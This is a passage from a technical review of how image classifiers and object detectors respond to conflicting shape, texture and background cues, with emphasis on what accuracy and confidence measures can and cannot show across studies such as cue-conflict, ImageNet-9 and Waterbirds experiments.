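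The network still gave the texture's class a higher probability than the shape's class in 23 of the 40 pictures, including 17 of the 20 animals. Judged only by which class scored higher, the network classifies animals by texture, but in most of these pictures it gave both classes very low probabilities. In an extreme case, an airplane filled with otter fur, the probability for "airplane" was practically zero, far below the 0.1% that each class would get if all 1,000 were equally likely. The network's top three answers for that picture were "hatchet", "nail" and "hook".

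Results for artifacts and animals may differ because of what the network saw in training. Baker and colleagues suggest that sofas come in many fabrics while leopards all have similar fur, so a network could learn to give texture less weight for artifacts. They also suggest that animals change their outline as they move, so shape is a less reliable cue for them. The experiment didn't vary the reliability of either cue, so it can't confirm these explanations.

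For 31 of the 40 pictures, the top answer was neither the shape's class nor the texture's. On average, other classes received 79% of the probability for artifacts and 95% for animals. That probability could have been spread over hundreds of classes or concentrated in one. Baker and colleagues show the five highest probabilities beside each picture but don't average them. Some of the mistakes they discuss from other experiments were fairly confident. VGG-19 called a glass figurine of a grand piano a "radio telescope" with 53% confidence, against 21% for "grand piano". AlexNet called a black silhouette of a lion a "goose", with more than twice the probability of any other class. So odd pictures can produce confident errors even when no texture points to the wrong class.

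When Baker and colleagues filled the same 40 outlines with black, VGG-19 put the right class among its top five for 20 of them. That fell to 8 when the outlines were filled with another object's texture, but also to 9 when they were plain red and 7 when they were white on a black background. Plain red isn't the texture of any particular object, although VGG-19 did output "fire engine" for a red cannon. The textures may therefore have hurt recognition mainly by making the silhouettes look unfamiliar, and less by adding evidence for another class.

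This is a small experiment with one network. Geirhos and colleagues confirmed that the networks recognised every texture by itself, but Baker and colleagues describe no such test. A low probability for "golf ball" could therefore be due to the teapot's shape or to the network's failure to recognise the dimpled texture even by itself.

Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021) made more realistic cue-conflict images with *3DB*, software that renders three-dimensional models of objects. It keeps an object's shape exactly the same and lets the experimenter control the pose, lighting and background. They put animal-skin textures on household objects such as mugs. A network trained on ImageNet did much worse with these textures, even on objects it had classified correctly with their normal ones. This is further evidence that texture affects classification in realistic scenes, but the drop in accuracy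 doesn't show whether the wrong answers matched the texture or how confident the network was in them.

### Confident texture errors on handwritten digits

Classifiers do make confident errors based on texture when texture predicted the class reliably enough in training. Besides the photographs with overlays, Park and colleagues tested handwritten digits, pairing particular textures with particular digits. They fitted simple classifiers on ten fixed representations, ranging from raw pixels to large pretrained networks, and varied how often the texture matched the digit in training. They then tested the classifiers on digits with the wrong texture.

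They also give a summary score for these conflict pictures, the sum of the error rate, the share of texture answers and the expected calibration error. They report the accuracy and the texture share separately, so subtracting gives the calibration error. When the texture had always matched in training, the classifiers were right on 0.5% of the conflict pictures and gave the texture's digit on 97.5%. The summary score was 2.930, which leaves a calibration error of 0.96. Because the accuracy was so close to zero, the calibration error is almost the same as the average confidence, which must have been about 96%.

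When the texture had matched only at the chance rate of 10%, accuracy was 58.9%, the texture share was 5.1% and the calibration error was 0.21. Average confidence can differ from accuracy by no more than the calibration error, so it was between 38% and 80%. When the match rate was 75%, accuracy was 38.3% and the calibration error was 0.38, so average confidence was at most 76%.

On conflict pictures, classifiers trained with a perfectly reliable texture were more confident on average than classifiers trained with an uninformative one, and nearly all of their answers followed the texture. Because the classifiers had different training data, the comparison supports the claim about reliability but not the claim about intensity. The case is also artificial, since no texture in ImageNet is likely to match its class every time, and the digits leave only ten possible answers, so the classifier couldn't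 answer "hatchet" or "radio telescope".

### Texture in the background

Geirhos and colleagues applied the texture to the white background as well as the object. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue that this unfairly favors texture, because convolutional networks collect evidence from every part of the image. In an additive network, each patch of background adds to the score of the texture's class, while evidence for the shape's class comes only from the object.

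Wolff and Wolff measured how much this matters. They covered the texture outside the object with a mask and ran the same ResNet-50 again. They also tried shrinking the masked pictures. Multiplying their shares by the fraction of pictures that matched either cue gives the answers as percentages of all pictures:

| Picture | Shape | Texture | Neither | Shape's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
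| Original conflict picture | 14% | 52% | 34% | 21.4% |
| Background masked | 44% | 22% | 34% | 66.3% |
| Shrunk to 50% | 50% | 7% | 43% | 87.7% |
| Shrunk to 25% | 38% | 5% | 57% | 89.1% |

Masking the background switched the network's preference from texture to shape without any retraining, so the original preference depended heavily on how much texture the pictures contained. Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, likewise found that shape bias rose as they faded out the background texture. In a control experiment by Geirhos and colleagues, the networks' texture bias was also weaker for textured silhouettes on a white background.

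The last two rows of the table show that a higher share of shape answers does not always mean better use of shape. Between them, the share rises from 87.7% to 89.1%, but the network recognises the shape in fewer pictures, 38% instead of 50%. The share rises only because texture answers fall by an even larger proportion.

Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, draw a similar conclusion about training on stylised pictures. They found that this training raised shape bias about as much as masking the background texture in test pictures did for ordinary networks. Masking a test picture can't change a network's ability to process shape, so a jump like the one from 22% to 81% could come largely from a weaker response to texture.

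A high probability for the texture's class on an original conflict picture therefore partly reflects how much texture the picture contains. Baker and colleagues kept the texture inside the outline, which may be one reason their texture probabilities were so low. None of these studies reports the softmax probability of the texture's class before and after masking the same picture.

Burgert and colleagues also point out that the repainted surface carries, as well as texture, colour and pieces of outline, such as the legs of chairs in a "chair texture", so an answer that matches the texture may not be a response to texture alone. They add that the human participants answered by clicking on icons showing the categories' silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to match shapes.

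Kim and colleagues tested how well style transfer separates the two cues. If it preserves an object's shape, networks should recognise the shape in conflict pictures best in the categories where they also do well on silhouettes and edge drawings. Accuracy on the shape correlated with accuracy on edge drawings but not on silhouettes, so style transfer preserves local contours better than overall form. Accuracy on the texture also correlated somewhat with accuracy on these shape-only pictures, which suggests that shape leaks into the texture. They then asked people to name both cues in each conflict picture. People identified the shape 78% of the time but the texture only 42% of the time. So when a network gives the texture's class a low probability, style transfer may have made the texture unrecognisable, even if the network recognised the source picture easily.

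### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues argue that conflict pictures don't measure how much a network relies on each cue in normal photographs, because the cue that wins may simply be more conspicuous. They therefore removed one cue at a time from photographs in the same 16 categories and measured the loss of accuracy. They removed texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges, and disrupted shape by cutting the picture into a grid and shuffling the pieces. Shuffling nine large pieces mainly disrupts the overall form, while shuffling 36 small ones also breaks up local contours.

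A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy on images without texture and 83% on images cut into nine shuffled pieces, but only 28% with 36 pieces. People kept 98%, 97% and 76%, respectively. Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks depend mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture. A ResNet-50 trained with a more modern procedure kept 62% with 36 pieces, so the network's design alone doesn't determine the weakness.

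Burgert and colleagues report accuracy under two rules, which gives some information about confidence. Their main results count an answer as right only if the correct category's softmax probability, summed over all the ImageNet classes that belong to it, is above 0.5. The second rule takes the highest-scoring answer regardless of its probability. On the original photographs, the two rules gave almost the same accuracy, 95.4% and 96.2%. After the shuffling into 36 pieces, they gave 27.6% and 36.1%. Roughly a quarter of the answers that were right by the second rule therefore fell short of the 0.5 threshold, compared with 5% or 6% after smoothing and less than 1% on the originals.

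Breaking up local contours lowered the network's confidence even in many answers it still got right, and smoothing the texture had a smaller effect of the same kind. This is how confidence should behave if it depends on evidence for the object. However, the experimenters had picked most of the photographs because a ResNet-50 classified them very confidently, so confidence had a lot of room to fall. The threshold of 0.5 also misses any fall that stays above it, such as one from 0.99 to 0.55, and a confident wrong answer counts the same as an unsure one.

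Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, dispute the comparison between cues because shuffling 36 pieces of an image may destroy more information about the object than smoothing does. If so, the larger loss of accuracy wouldn't show that the network relies more on shape. Burgert and colleagues did check how strongly each operation changed edges and fine detail, but such measures can be misleading. For example, shifting a photograph sideways by five pixels sharply lowers the shape scores without making the object harder to recognise.

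Jiang and colleagues therefore estimated how much information about the category each operation removed. They described every picture with a fixed set of hand-designed features, which don't depend on any of the tested networks, and found the combinations of features that best separated the 16 categories in the clean pictures. For each set of pictures they then calculated $J$, the spread between the categories divided by the spread within them. The damage done by an operation is

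$$1 - \frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}$$

For example, if blurring reduced $J$ from 2.0 to 1.2, the damage would be 0.4. They applied blur, which removes texture, and a smooth warping, which distorts shape, at many strengths, and compared accuracy where the two did similar damage. All five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from the blur than from the warping. By this measure, the networks depend more on texture, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues found.

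The result depends on the choice of scale. If the hand-designed features are more sensitive to warping than a trained network is, a "matched" warp would be too mild a test. Jiang and colleagues also replaced the shuffling with warping, because shuffling creates artificial edges and mixes pieces of the object and background. Their disagreement with Burgert and colleagues could therefore come from the new operation as well as from the matching. They acknowledge that their conclusion holds only for the operations and features they used.

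The same problem would affect any study of confidence that used these methods. Suppose confidence falls by 10 points when we smooth a picture and by 40 points when we shuffle it. To conclude that confidence depends more on shape than on texture, we would need to know how much evidence each operation removed.

### Measuring each cue separately

Kim and colleagues propose measuring how well a network recognises shape and texture separately before testing which it relies on more. They collected 300 pictures for each of 20 categories. Ten, such as hourglass, have a distinctive shape, and the other ten, such as strawberry, have a distinctive texture. For the shape categories, they extracted white contours on a black background. For the texture categories, they cut patches from inside the object and rearranged them. Each test picture therefore contains only one cue, so the two cues never conflict.

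Their score for each cue uses the rank of that cue's correct class among all the classes. A rank of 1 scores 1, a rank of 2 scores 1/2 and a rank of 100 scores 1/100, and these values are averaged over the cue's pictures. Unlike the usual shape bias, the two scores distinguish a network that recognises both cues well from one that recognises neither. The preference for a cue is its score divided by the sum of the two scores. An ordinary ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49, close to even, compared with 0.77 on the pictures of Geirhos and colleagues.

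Their experiment with quantisation, which stores a network's numbers with fewer bits to save memory, shows why the separate scores matter. As they reduced the precision from 32 bits to 2, the networks' shape bias on the original conflict pictures rose, but the separate scores for shape and texture both fell. The rise in shape bias reflected a change in the balance between the two abilities, not better recognition of shape.

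The new score has limits too. The preference compares contours of hourglasses with patches of strawberries, so it combines results from different categories, and it doesn't measure what happens when both cues are in one picture. It also measures rank rather than confidence, so a class in second place earns 1/2 whether its probability is 0.49 or 0.0001. But the separate pictures would make a useful baseline for a study of confidence, because testing whether a classifier adds up two conflicting cues requires knowing how much evidence each provides alone.

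### Squares and circles

The position paper *CNNs Don't See Shape* (Kayyam, 2026) defends the original conclusion with much simpler pictures. In the training pictures, every square was striped and every circle was dotted, so a network could solve the task perfectly using either shape or texture. The objects varied in size and position on a plain background, with the texture only inside the shape, so the texture's location did not reveal the class. Kayyam trained small networks from scratch, ten times for each condition, and then tested them with the textures swapped, with texture alone and with shape alone.

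The networks were almost perfect when the two cues agreed, but their accuracy collapsed when the cues conflicted, because their answers followed the texture. They also did better with texture alone than with shape alone, so the conflict test and the removal test agreed in this experiment. Kayyam found a similar pattern with textured versions of two standard sets of small pictures, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing. Neither background texture nor leftovers from style transfer can explain these results, so they answer those two criticisms well. The paper's abstract also addresses the finding that networks depend on local shape, arguing that sensitivity to fragments of contour isn't an understanding of overall shape. Baker and colleagues have evidence for this distinction. When they rearranged the parts of six silhouettes, VGG-19 still had the right class in its top five for five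 of them, while people mostly failed to recognise the objects.

Both cues were always right in training, so a difference in reliability can't explain the preference for texture. The preference looks more like the effect of availability that Hermann and colleagues describe, because stripes and dots are easy to detect in a small area, while a square has to be assembled from distant edges. Kayyam attributes the preference to the design of convolutional networks, which combine information from small areas first. But a network with no convolutions in the same comparison also did better with texture than with shape, so convolution can't be the whole explanation. The network that Geirhos and colleagues trained on stylised pictures had the same design as the texture-biased one, which also counts against a purely architectural cause. Kayyam replies that such training changes the behaviour but not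 the mechanism, so the bias can return when the pictures change.

Kayyam reports accuracy. With only two classes, a network that chooses the texture's class must give that class a probability above 50%, so it can't produce the very low texture probabilities that Baker and colleagues found among 1,000 classes. The probability could still be only slightly above 50%.

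## ImageNet objects moved to other backgrounds

Backgrounds are easier to isolate than textures because an experimenter can replace the scene without repainting the object. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) gave a well-known early illustration of why backgrounds matter, using three photographs of cows with labels and scores from ClarifAI, a commercial recogniser. For a cow on a pasture, "cow" scored 0.99. For two pictures of cows on beaches, "cow" wasn't among the top five labels, while "no person", "water" and "beach" scored between 0.94 and 0.99.

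These scores can't be softmax probabilities, because "water" and "beach" add up to more than 1. ClarifAI seems to have scored each label separately, so a high score for "beach", which was also correct, didn't lower the score for "cow". The recogniser left out the cow rather than confidently identifying it as something else. The photographs were also unedited, so the cows on the beaches may have been harder to recognise for reasons other than the background. In the paper's main experiment, on pictures from fixed wildlife cameras, the error rate rose from 19.06% at camera locations included in training to 41.04% at new ones. These rates don't measure how confident the classifier was in its errors.

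### Nine classes and seven altered versions

Xiao and colleagues controlled the background directly. They grouped 370 ImageNet classes into nine broad ones (dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish) to make ImageNet-9, which has 450 test pictures per class. They cut out the objects with GrabCut, an algorithm that separates an object from its surroundings, and removed bad cut-outs from the test set by hand.

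Four of the seven altered versions keep the object. The accuracies in the table are for a ResNet-50 trained on all the ImageNet pictures from the nine classes.

| Version | Background | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Unchanged | 96.3% |
| Same class | From a random picture of the object's own class | 89.9% |
| Object only | Black | 84.1% |
| Random class | From a picture of a randomly chosen class | 75.6% |
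| Next class | Always from the class that follows the object's class in a fixed order | 71.2% |

The other three versions keep the background and remove the object. One blacks out the rectangle around the object, and another blacks out only the object, which leaves its silhouette. The third covers the rectangle with copies of a strip of the surrounding background. Xiao and colleagues avoided using an image generator to fill the rectangle because it might have learned to fill a hole in a picture of a flower with an insect. The rectangles still reveal some information about the object's class, unlike web photographs that never contained the object. A network trained only on objects against black classified about 23% of the background-only pictures correctly, compared with 11% for guessing, apparently because the size of the removed rectangle is a clue to the class.

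### Why the same-class version is the control

The images have the usual pasting artifacts, the cut-outs keep traces of their old background, and the object may be the wrong size for the new scene. The same-class and random-class versions share these flaws, so the difference in accuracy between them mostly reflects the effect of the background's class.

A ResNet-50 trained on the whole of ImageNet scored 96.2% on the original pictures, 82.3% with same-class backgrounds and 76.3% with random ones. Misleading scenes don't explain the whole 19.9-point drop from the originals to the random backgrounds, because the model lost 13.9 of those points even when the new background came from the right class.

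The accuracy gap between same-class and random backgrounds was 6 to 14 points for five networks trained on ImageNet and 13 to 22 points for five trained only on the nine classes. Xiao and colleagues tried to explain this difference but couldn't. Training with 144 narrow classes instead of nine broad ones reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, and adding more training pictures had no noticeable effect.

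Their estimate that about 35% of pictures require the background for a correct answer lacks this control. It counts pictures that a network classified correctly in the original but got wrong when the same object had a random background. That network's accuracy was 86.0% on the originals, 73.8% with same-class backgrounds and 53.6% with random ones. More than a third of the drop between originals and random backgrounds therefore came from pasting in a different scene of the right class, so 35% is probably too high.

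All of these results are accuracies, so they don't measure how much backgrounds change confidence. If a random background lowered the probability of "dog" from 0.95 to 0.55 in every picture of a dog, "dog" would still be the top answer and the accuracy gap would be zero. A gap of 6 to 22 points is good evidence that backgrounds affect answers.

### Training determines which backgrounds help

Xiao and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on each version and tested it on the others. The rows of this table list the training versions, and the columns show the network's accuracy with each type of background.

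| Trained on | Same class | Random class | Next class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pictures | 73.8% | 53.6% | 48.8% |
| Same-class backgrounds | 74.4% | 51.4% | 45.4% |
| Random backgrounds | 71.3% | 71.5% | 71.1% |
| Next-class backgrounds | 48.5% | 53.3% | 78.1% |

The network trained on random backgrounds was about equally accurate with all three types. Given only a background, with the object tiled over, it was right 14.6% of the time, compared with 40.5% for the network trained on original pictures. Training on cut-outs doesn't explain the improvement, since the network trained on same-class backgrounds was also trained on cut-outs and still did badly on random backgrounds.

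After this training, accuracy on the original pictures was 73.2%, down from 86.0%. The network trained on same-class backgrounds scored 75.0% on the originals, so most of the drop comes from training on pasted pictures, and less than two points from losing the background as a cue.

The last row is the most informative about the effect of the background's reliability. In that training set, objects of each class always appeared on backgrounds from one particular other class, so the background predicted the label perfectly. The network was 30 points less accurate on backgrounds that naturally matched the object than on the mismatched ones it had learned. Its accuracy depended on the association in the training pictures, as Park and colleagues found with textures. The experiment varies the background's reliability but keeps its size roughly the same, so it doesn't test whether a larger background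 would have a larger effect.

### Backgrounds found by search

In this work, 87.5% of objects are vulnerable to an adversarial background, meaning that at least one background makes the network predict the background's class. One background from an insect picture made a ResNet-50 classify up to 52% of the non-insect objects as insects. For 66.55% of the non-insect objects, at least one of the insect backgrounds caused this error.

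The 87.5% is a worst case because the experimenters tried many backgrounds on each object and counted a success if any of them fooled the network. Suppose each of 1,000 backgrounds has a 0.2% chance of fooling a network about a particular object, independently of the others. The chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.998^{1000}$, or about 86%, even though a background picked at random would almost never work. In the actual experiment, a few backgrounds fooled the network far more often than the rest.

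The ordinary test sets put an upper limit on how often the network typically chooses the background's class. The ResNet-50 trained on the nine classes misclassified 24.4% of pictures with random backgrounds and 28.8% of those with next-class backgrounds. These figures include errors unrelated to the background, so the network can't have chosen the background's class more often than that. Errors caused by the background are rarer in unedited pictures. According to Xiao and colleagues, misleading backgrounds caused a network trained on the original pictures to misclassify only about 3% of them.

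Even a successful search says little about confidence. With nine classes, the background's class could win with a probability barely above 11%.

Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, ran a search that gives a more representative figure. Li pasted eight kinds of object, such as cars and cats, onto eight kinds of background, such as sea and grass. The objects came from COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes. Li used 20 ImageNet classifiers to find the hardest of the 40,320 possible one-to-one pairings of objects and backgrounds, then tested that pairing on 20 other ImageNet classifiers with new photographs.

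On new photographs, average accuracy was 43.7% for the hardest pairing and 50.3% for random pairings, a loss of 6.6 points, with a lower bound of 4.2 points. The new photographs were necessary because a search tends to select pairings that happen to be hard on the pictures it uses. On the original pictures, the loss was 7.4 points, but a cautious lower bound that allowed for the search was only 1.3 points.

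To control for artefacts, Li pasted each object back onto its original background. The main result covers only the 14 held-out classifiers whose number of correct answers changed by no more than 8 in 800 under this control. The loss was almost the same with all 20 included.

Airplanes over buildings and trucks over the sea caused much of the effect. For the classifiers used to choose the pairing, accuracy on airplanes was 51 points lower over buildings than over plain grey, but only 4 points lower over clouds. For dogs, no background lowered accuracy by more than about 2 points. The rarity of a combination doesn't explain the pattern alone. Buildings appear in 37% of COCO's airplane photographs, while the sea appears in only 2% of its truck photographs, though these classifiers weren't trained on COCO.

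Familiar backgrounds didn't help much either. Airplanes were slightly harder to recognise against the sky than against grey. If the sky adds evidence for "airplane", as the additive account predicts, something else in the composite must have outweighed it. Xiao and colleagues' nine-class network did benefit from matching backgrounds, scoring 89.9% with them and 84.1% on black. It had learned a coarser task and relied more on backgrounds in general, which may be why the results differ. Li chose each answer by summing softmax probabilities, but the results are again accuracies.

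### Measuring the probability itself

Two recent studies recorded scores related to confidence on ImageNet-9. *DECAF* (Lei You, 2026) measured the softmax probability that 72 networks gave the right class before and after only the background changed. Twenty-four were existing ImageNet classifiers. The other 48 had further training on four versions of ImageNet-9 so that they would depend on backgrounds to different degrees.

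Confidence here means the probability of the *predicted* class, so this measure isn't quite confidence. When a network changes its answer from "dog" to "fish", the probability of "dog" may fall to 0.1 while the network's confidence stays at 0.9. For the ImageNet classifiers, the probability of each broad class is the sum of the probabilities of the ImageNet classes within it. ImageNet also has many classes outside the nine broad ones, so the nine sums can total less than 1. If "dog" falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the missing 0.3 may have gone to the class that the new background suggests, to another animal or to a piece of furniture.

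*DECAF* counts a background as consequential if the network classifies the object correctly on a same-class background but, on a random one, either changes its answer or loses at least 0.20 of its confidence in the right class, measured as an absolute drop. This criterion catches a fall from 0.95 to 0.60 that accuracy would miss, but it groups that fall with changed answers and excludes a fall from 0.95 to 0.76. The study mainly tests how well different scores identify consequential backgrounds, so we can't determine the typical size of the fall from its results.

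A steady probability after one background swap doesn't establish that a network ignores the background. One experiment used pairs of pictures in which the swap changed the right class's probability by less than 0.02. The backgrounds were then altered in other ways, such as blurring them, adding noise or shuffling patches. In some cases, the network's answer changed or the probability shifted by 0.20 or more. These alterations could have had effects of their own, however, since blur and noise make any scene look unusual.

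*Inference Dynamics* (Wang and Lu, 2026) measures how much the logit of the predicted class falls when a cue is removed. Its main tests use Waterbirds and a similar dataset of cars, and an additional test uses the same-class and random-class versions of ImageNet-9. A fall in a single logit is hard to interpret because an equal change to every logit leaves the probabilities the same. Wang and Lu also keep only the pictures in which the logit falls by more than a threshold, so an average over these pictures would exaggerate the overall effect of backgrounds.

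Their experiment mainly examines where in the network the cue has its influence. They replaced the network's features at the cue's location with features from a matching picture without the cue, one layer at a time. This reversed most of the cue's effect on the logit in the earlier layers, but it stopped working in later layers because the influence no longer depended on features at that location. Like Karjauv's results, this suggests that the background's contribution can't be cleanly separated from the object's by position in the later layers.

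Neither study shows how confident a typical network is when it gives the wrong answer on a swapped ImageNet background. Sahoo and colleagues directly measured the change in the logit gap using paired swaps of bird backgrounds, described later.

### Detectors that lose the object

An object detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives each box a label and a score. In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) tested how five detectors respond to a changed background. They used COCO objects pasted onto background photographs of places, which were selected to contain no detectable objects of their own.

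They ranked the new backgrounds by how strongly the object and the type of place go together. If $P(o)$ is the share of pictures that contain the object, $P(p)$ the share that show the place, and $P(o,p)$ the share with both, the score is

$$\frac{\log \frac{P(o,p)}{P(o)P(p)}}{-\log P(o,p)}$$

The score is zero when an object and a background occur together as often as chance predicts, positive when they occur together more often, and negative when they occur together less often. Pizza, for example, scores 0.87 with pizzerias and −0.18 with zen gardens.

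On pictures with a single object, counting only boxes with a score of at least 0.25, the detectors missed 90% to 227% more objects, depending on the detector, while false alarms fell by 33% to 61%. The detectors were therefore mostly failing to report objects rather than replacing them with wrong ones.

A detector can miss an object because the object's box scores below the threshold or because there is no suitable box. To separate the two cases, Zlotnikov and colleagues removed the 0.25 threshold and counted the objects that had a candidate, their term for any box that overlaps the object well enough. They then compared the scores of objects that had a candidate both before and after the swap. The table sorts the new backgrounds into five equal groups.

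| Match between object and place | Change in share of objects with a candidate | Change in score where a candidate survives |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest | −22.5% | −3.3% |
| Second | −7.3% | +0.3% |
| Middle | −3.6% | +0.8% |
| Fourth | −5.9% | +0.7% |
| Strongest | −9.9% | −0.6% |

In the least compatible scenes, more than a fifth of the candidates disappeared, but the rest scored almost as high as before. Similarly, in the full distribution of scores, many more objects scored zero after the swap, meaning they had no suitable box, while the number with middling scores rose only slightly.

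An average would have hidden the difference between objects that lose their box and objects that keep it. Suppose every object scored 0.80 on its original background. If 22.5% of them lose their box and the scores of the rest fall by 3.3%, the average is 0.60, counting a missing box as zero. Someone who saw only that average might conclude that the new background had moderately lowered the detector's confidence for every object, when the objects that kept their box still scored about 0.77.

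The table also shows that a familiar scene doesn't always help. Detectors lost the fewest candidates in the middle group, and lost more when object and place went together most strongly. Zlotnikov and colleagues suggest that a detector learns the specific lighting, size and position that objects usually have in familiar scenes, and that a pasted object doesn't match them. Pasting can't be the only cause, because they found a weaker version of the pattern in unedited COCO photographs. There, detectors missed 29% to 66% more objects in the least compatible fifth than in the middle fifth, and 8% to 23% more in the most compatible fifth. These photographs also differ in other ways, so background may not be the only reason.

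### How firm the all-or-nothing pattern is

The stable scores describe only the objects that remained in the comparison after the swap. Suppose half the objects score 0.9 and half score 0.4 on their original backgrounds, and a new background causes many of the lower-scoring objects to drop out without changing the other scores. The remaining scores would be perfectly stable, but only because the objects with the most fragile scores were no longer counted. A fairer test would also report the original scores of the objects that dropped out.

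The distinction between "no candidate" and "low confidence" also depends partly on the definition of a candidate. In the protocol Zlotnikov and colleagues describe, a box must score at least 0.01 to count as a candidate, so an object whose score fell from 0.60 to 0.005 would count as a lost candidate, not as a loss of confidence. The definition also covers overlap but not the label, so a surviving candidate may have the wrong label.

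Lowering the threshold tested whether the missing objects had scored just below the usual cut-off. This recovered some of them, but a substantial share remained missing even with the threshold near zero. So loss of confidence explains some of the misses, and the scores of the other objects fell too far for any practical threshold to recover them.

At least in these five detectors, scores seem to stay nearly constant only when the object moves from one natural scene to another. With smooth random noise behind the object, the share of objects with a candidate fell by 8.4% and the scores of the remaining candidates fell by 6.3%. With a solid colour, they fell by 2.8% and 3.0%. Confidence fell about as much as detection in these cases, so a detector's scores can decline gradually when the background changes.

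### A missing box and a wrong label

A classifier's softmax probabilities must add up to 1, so if a beach background lowers the probability of "cow", the combined probability of the other classes must rise, and one of them may end up with a high probability. A detector scores possible boxes and can return none, so it can miss the cow without raising the score of another label. This is consistent with the fall in false alarms.

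The two failures also need different safeguards. A selective classifier can withhold a wrong label if its confidence is low. A missing box has no score, so raising the threshold can't flag it and would only remove more boxes. The reported boxes would still score about as high as usual, so checking their scores wouldn't reveal the missing cow. Noticing it would require some other check, such as a second sensor.

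The results for detectors show that a background can almost completely suppress detection of an object in some pictures while barely affecting its score in others, but they don't establish whether a classifier's confidence depends on the background. A classifier might likewise keep a high probability for "dog" in most pictures and lose it almost entirely in a few, or its probability might fall slightly in all of them. Accuracy on ImageNet-9 is compatible with both patterns. Telling them apart would require the distribution of the changes in probability across pictures as well as the average.

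## Confidence on the minority groups of Waterbirds and CelebA

Jones and colleagues plotted the distribution of confidence scores for five datasets, including Waterbirds and CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. They compared the group on which a classifier was least accurate with the whole test set, without altering any pictures.

### Pasted birds and unedited faces

Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds from two existing photograph collections. They cut out birds from one, which has species labels and exact outlines, and pasted them onto oceans, lakes, bamboo forests or broadleaf forests from the other. They labeled seabirds (such as albatrosses and puffins) and waterfowl (such as mallards and grebes) as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. In the training set, they gave 95% of each type the matching background, which left only 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds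 on land.

The Waterbirds test set places half the birds of each type on water and half on land, so that accuracy can be measured on the rare combinations of bird and background. It contains 642 waterbirds on land, according to *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025). Average accuracy weights each group by its share of the training set, so it describes accuracy on pictures like those in training.

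CelebA's photographs are unedited. The classifier has to decide whether a person has blond hair, and the spurious cue is the person's gender as recorded in the dataset. *SAGE* (2026) lists the number of training pictures in each group:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Not blond | 71,629 | 66,874 |
| Blond | 22,880 | 1,387 |

Blond men make up 0.9% of CelebA's 162,770 pictures. In total, 98% of the men and 76% of the women are not blond. Someone who knew only the gender should therefore answer "not blond" for everyone, with a probability of 0.98 for men and 0.76 for women. Gender alone changes only how confident the answer should be, whereas in Waterbirds the background alone changes the best answer.

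Gender can still change the answer when the classifier combines it with the evidence from the hair. The probabilities of 0.98 and 0.76 differ by 2.73 in log-odds. If hair and gender are independent given the label, hair that justifies a 90% probability of "blond" for a woman justifies only 37% for a man. A classifier that weighted both correctly would label the man "not blond" with 63% confidence.

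### Accuracy under ordinary training

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all training pictures, so small groups have little influence. Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks this way, starting from ImageNet-pretrained versions. The table shows test accuracy for three variants. The weight penalty discourages large weights and keeps the network from fitting the training pictures perfectly.

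| Ordinary training | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long training, usual penalty | 97.3% | 60.0% | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| Strong weight penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% | 95.8% | 37.8% |
| One pass through the pictures | 93.8% | 6.7% | 94.6% | 25.0% |

After one pass through the training data, the Waterbirds network did almost as badly on its worst group as a classifier that used only the background, which would get every minority picture wrong. Longer training raised accuracy on that group to 60.0%. Average accuracy changed by less than four points, so it gives little indication of how much a network relies on the background.

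More recent results are similar. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) lists worst-group accuracies of 74.9% on Waterbirds and 46.9% on CelebA for ordinary training. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024), in *Out of Spuriousity*, report 74.9% and 49.7%. Fully trained networks with the usual penalty tend to get more than half of the worst group right on Waterbirds and slightly less than half on CelebA, and this difference matters for confidence.

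The long-trained networks classified at least 99.9% of the training pictures correctly in every group. Their loss was close to zero, which means that they gave the right label a probability close to 100%, even for the 56 waterbirds on land. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) investigates whether networks memorise such atypical pictures. If they do, high confidence on the training pictures wouldn't show that the network had learned to give the bird more weight than the background, which can only be tested on new pictures.

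### Scores with a sign

Jones and colleagues trained their Waterbirds and CelebA networks with the same long-training settings. Their confidence score is half the log-odds of the predicted class, so a probability of 50% scores 0, 88% scores 1 and 98% scores 2. This scale spreads out probabilities near 100%, which makes the distribution easier to see. For $K$ classes, they add $\tfrac{1}{2}\log(K-1)$, so the score is still 0 when all classes are equally likely.

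The signed margin is this score with a minus sign for wrong answers, so a threshold of 1 removes every picture with a signed margin between −1 and 1. The worst groups had lower signed margins than the test pictures as a whole, and disproportionately many confident mistakes. On Waterbirds, the worst group's margins also varied more than those of the other groups and had a longer tail on the negative side, with a skewness of −0.30. The networks were therefore confidently right about some birds in this group and confidently wrong about others, rather than just slightly less sure about each one.

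### Accuracy as the threshold rises

As Jones and colleagues raised the confidence threshold, average accuracy rose on all five datasets. On CelebA, accuracy in the worst group fell, so within that group the classifier was more likely to be wrong about the pictures it was more confident about. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy first rose and then fell, but the changes were small except at low coverage, where few answers remain.

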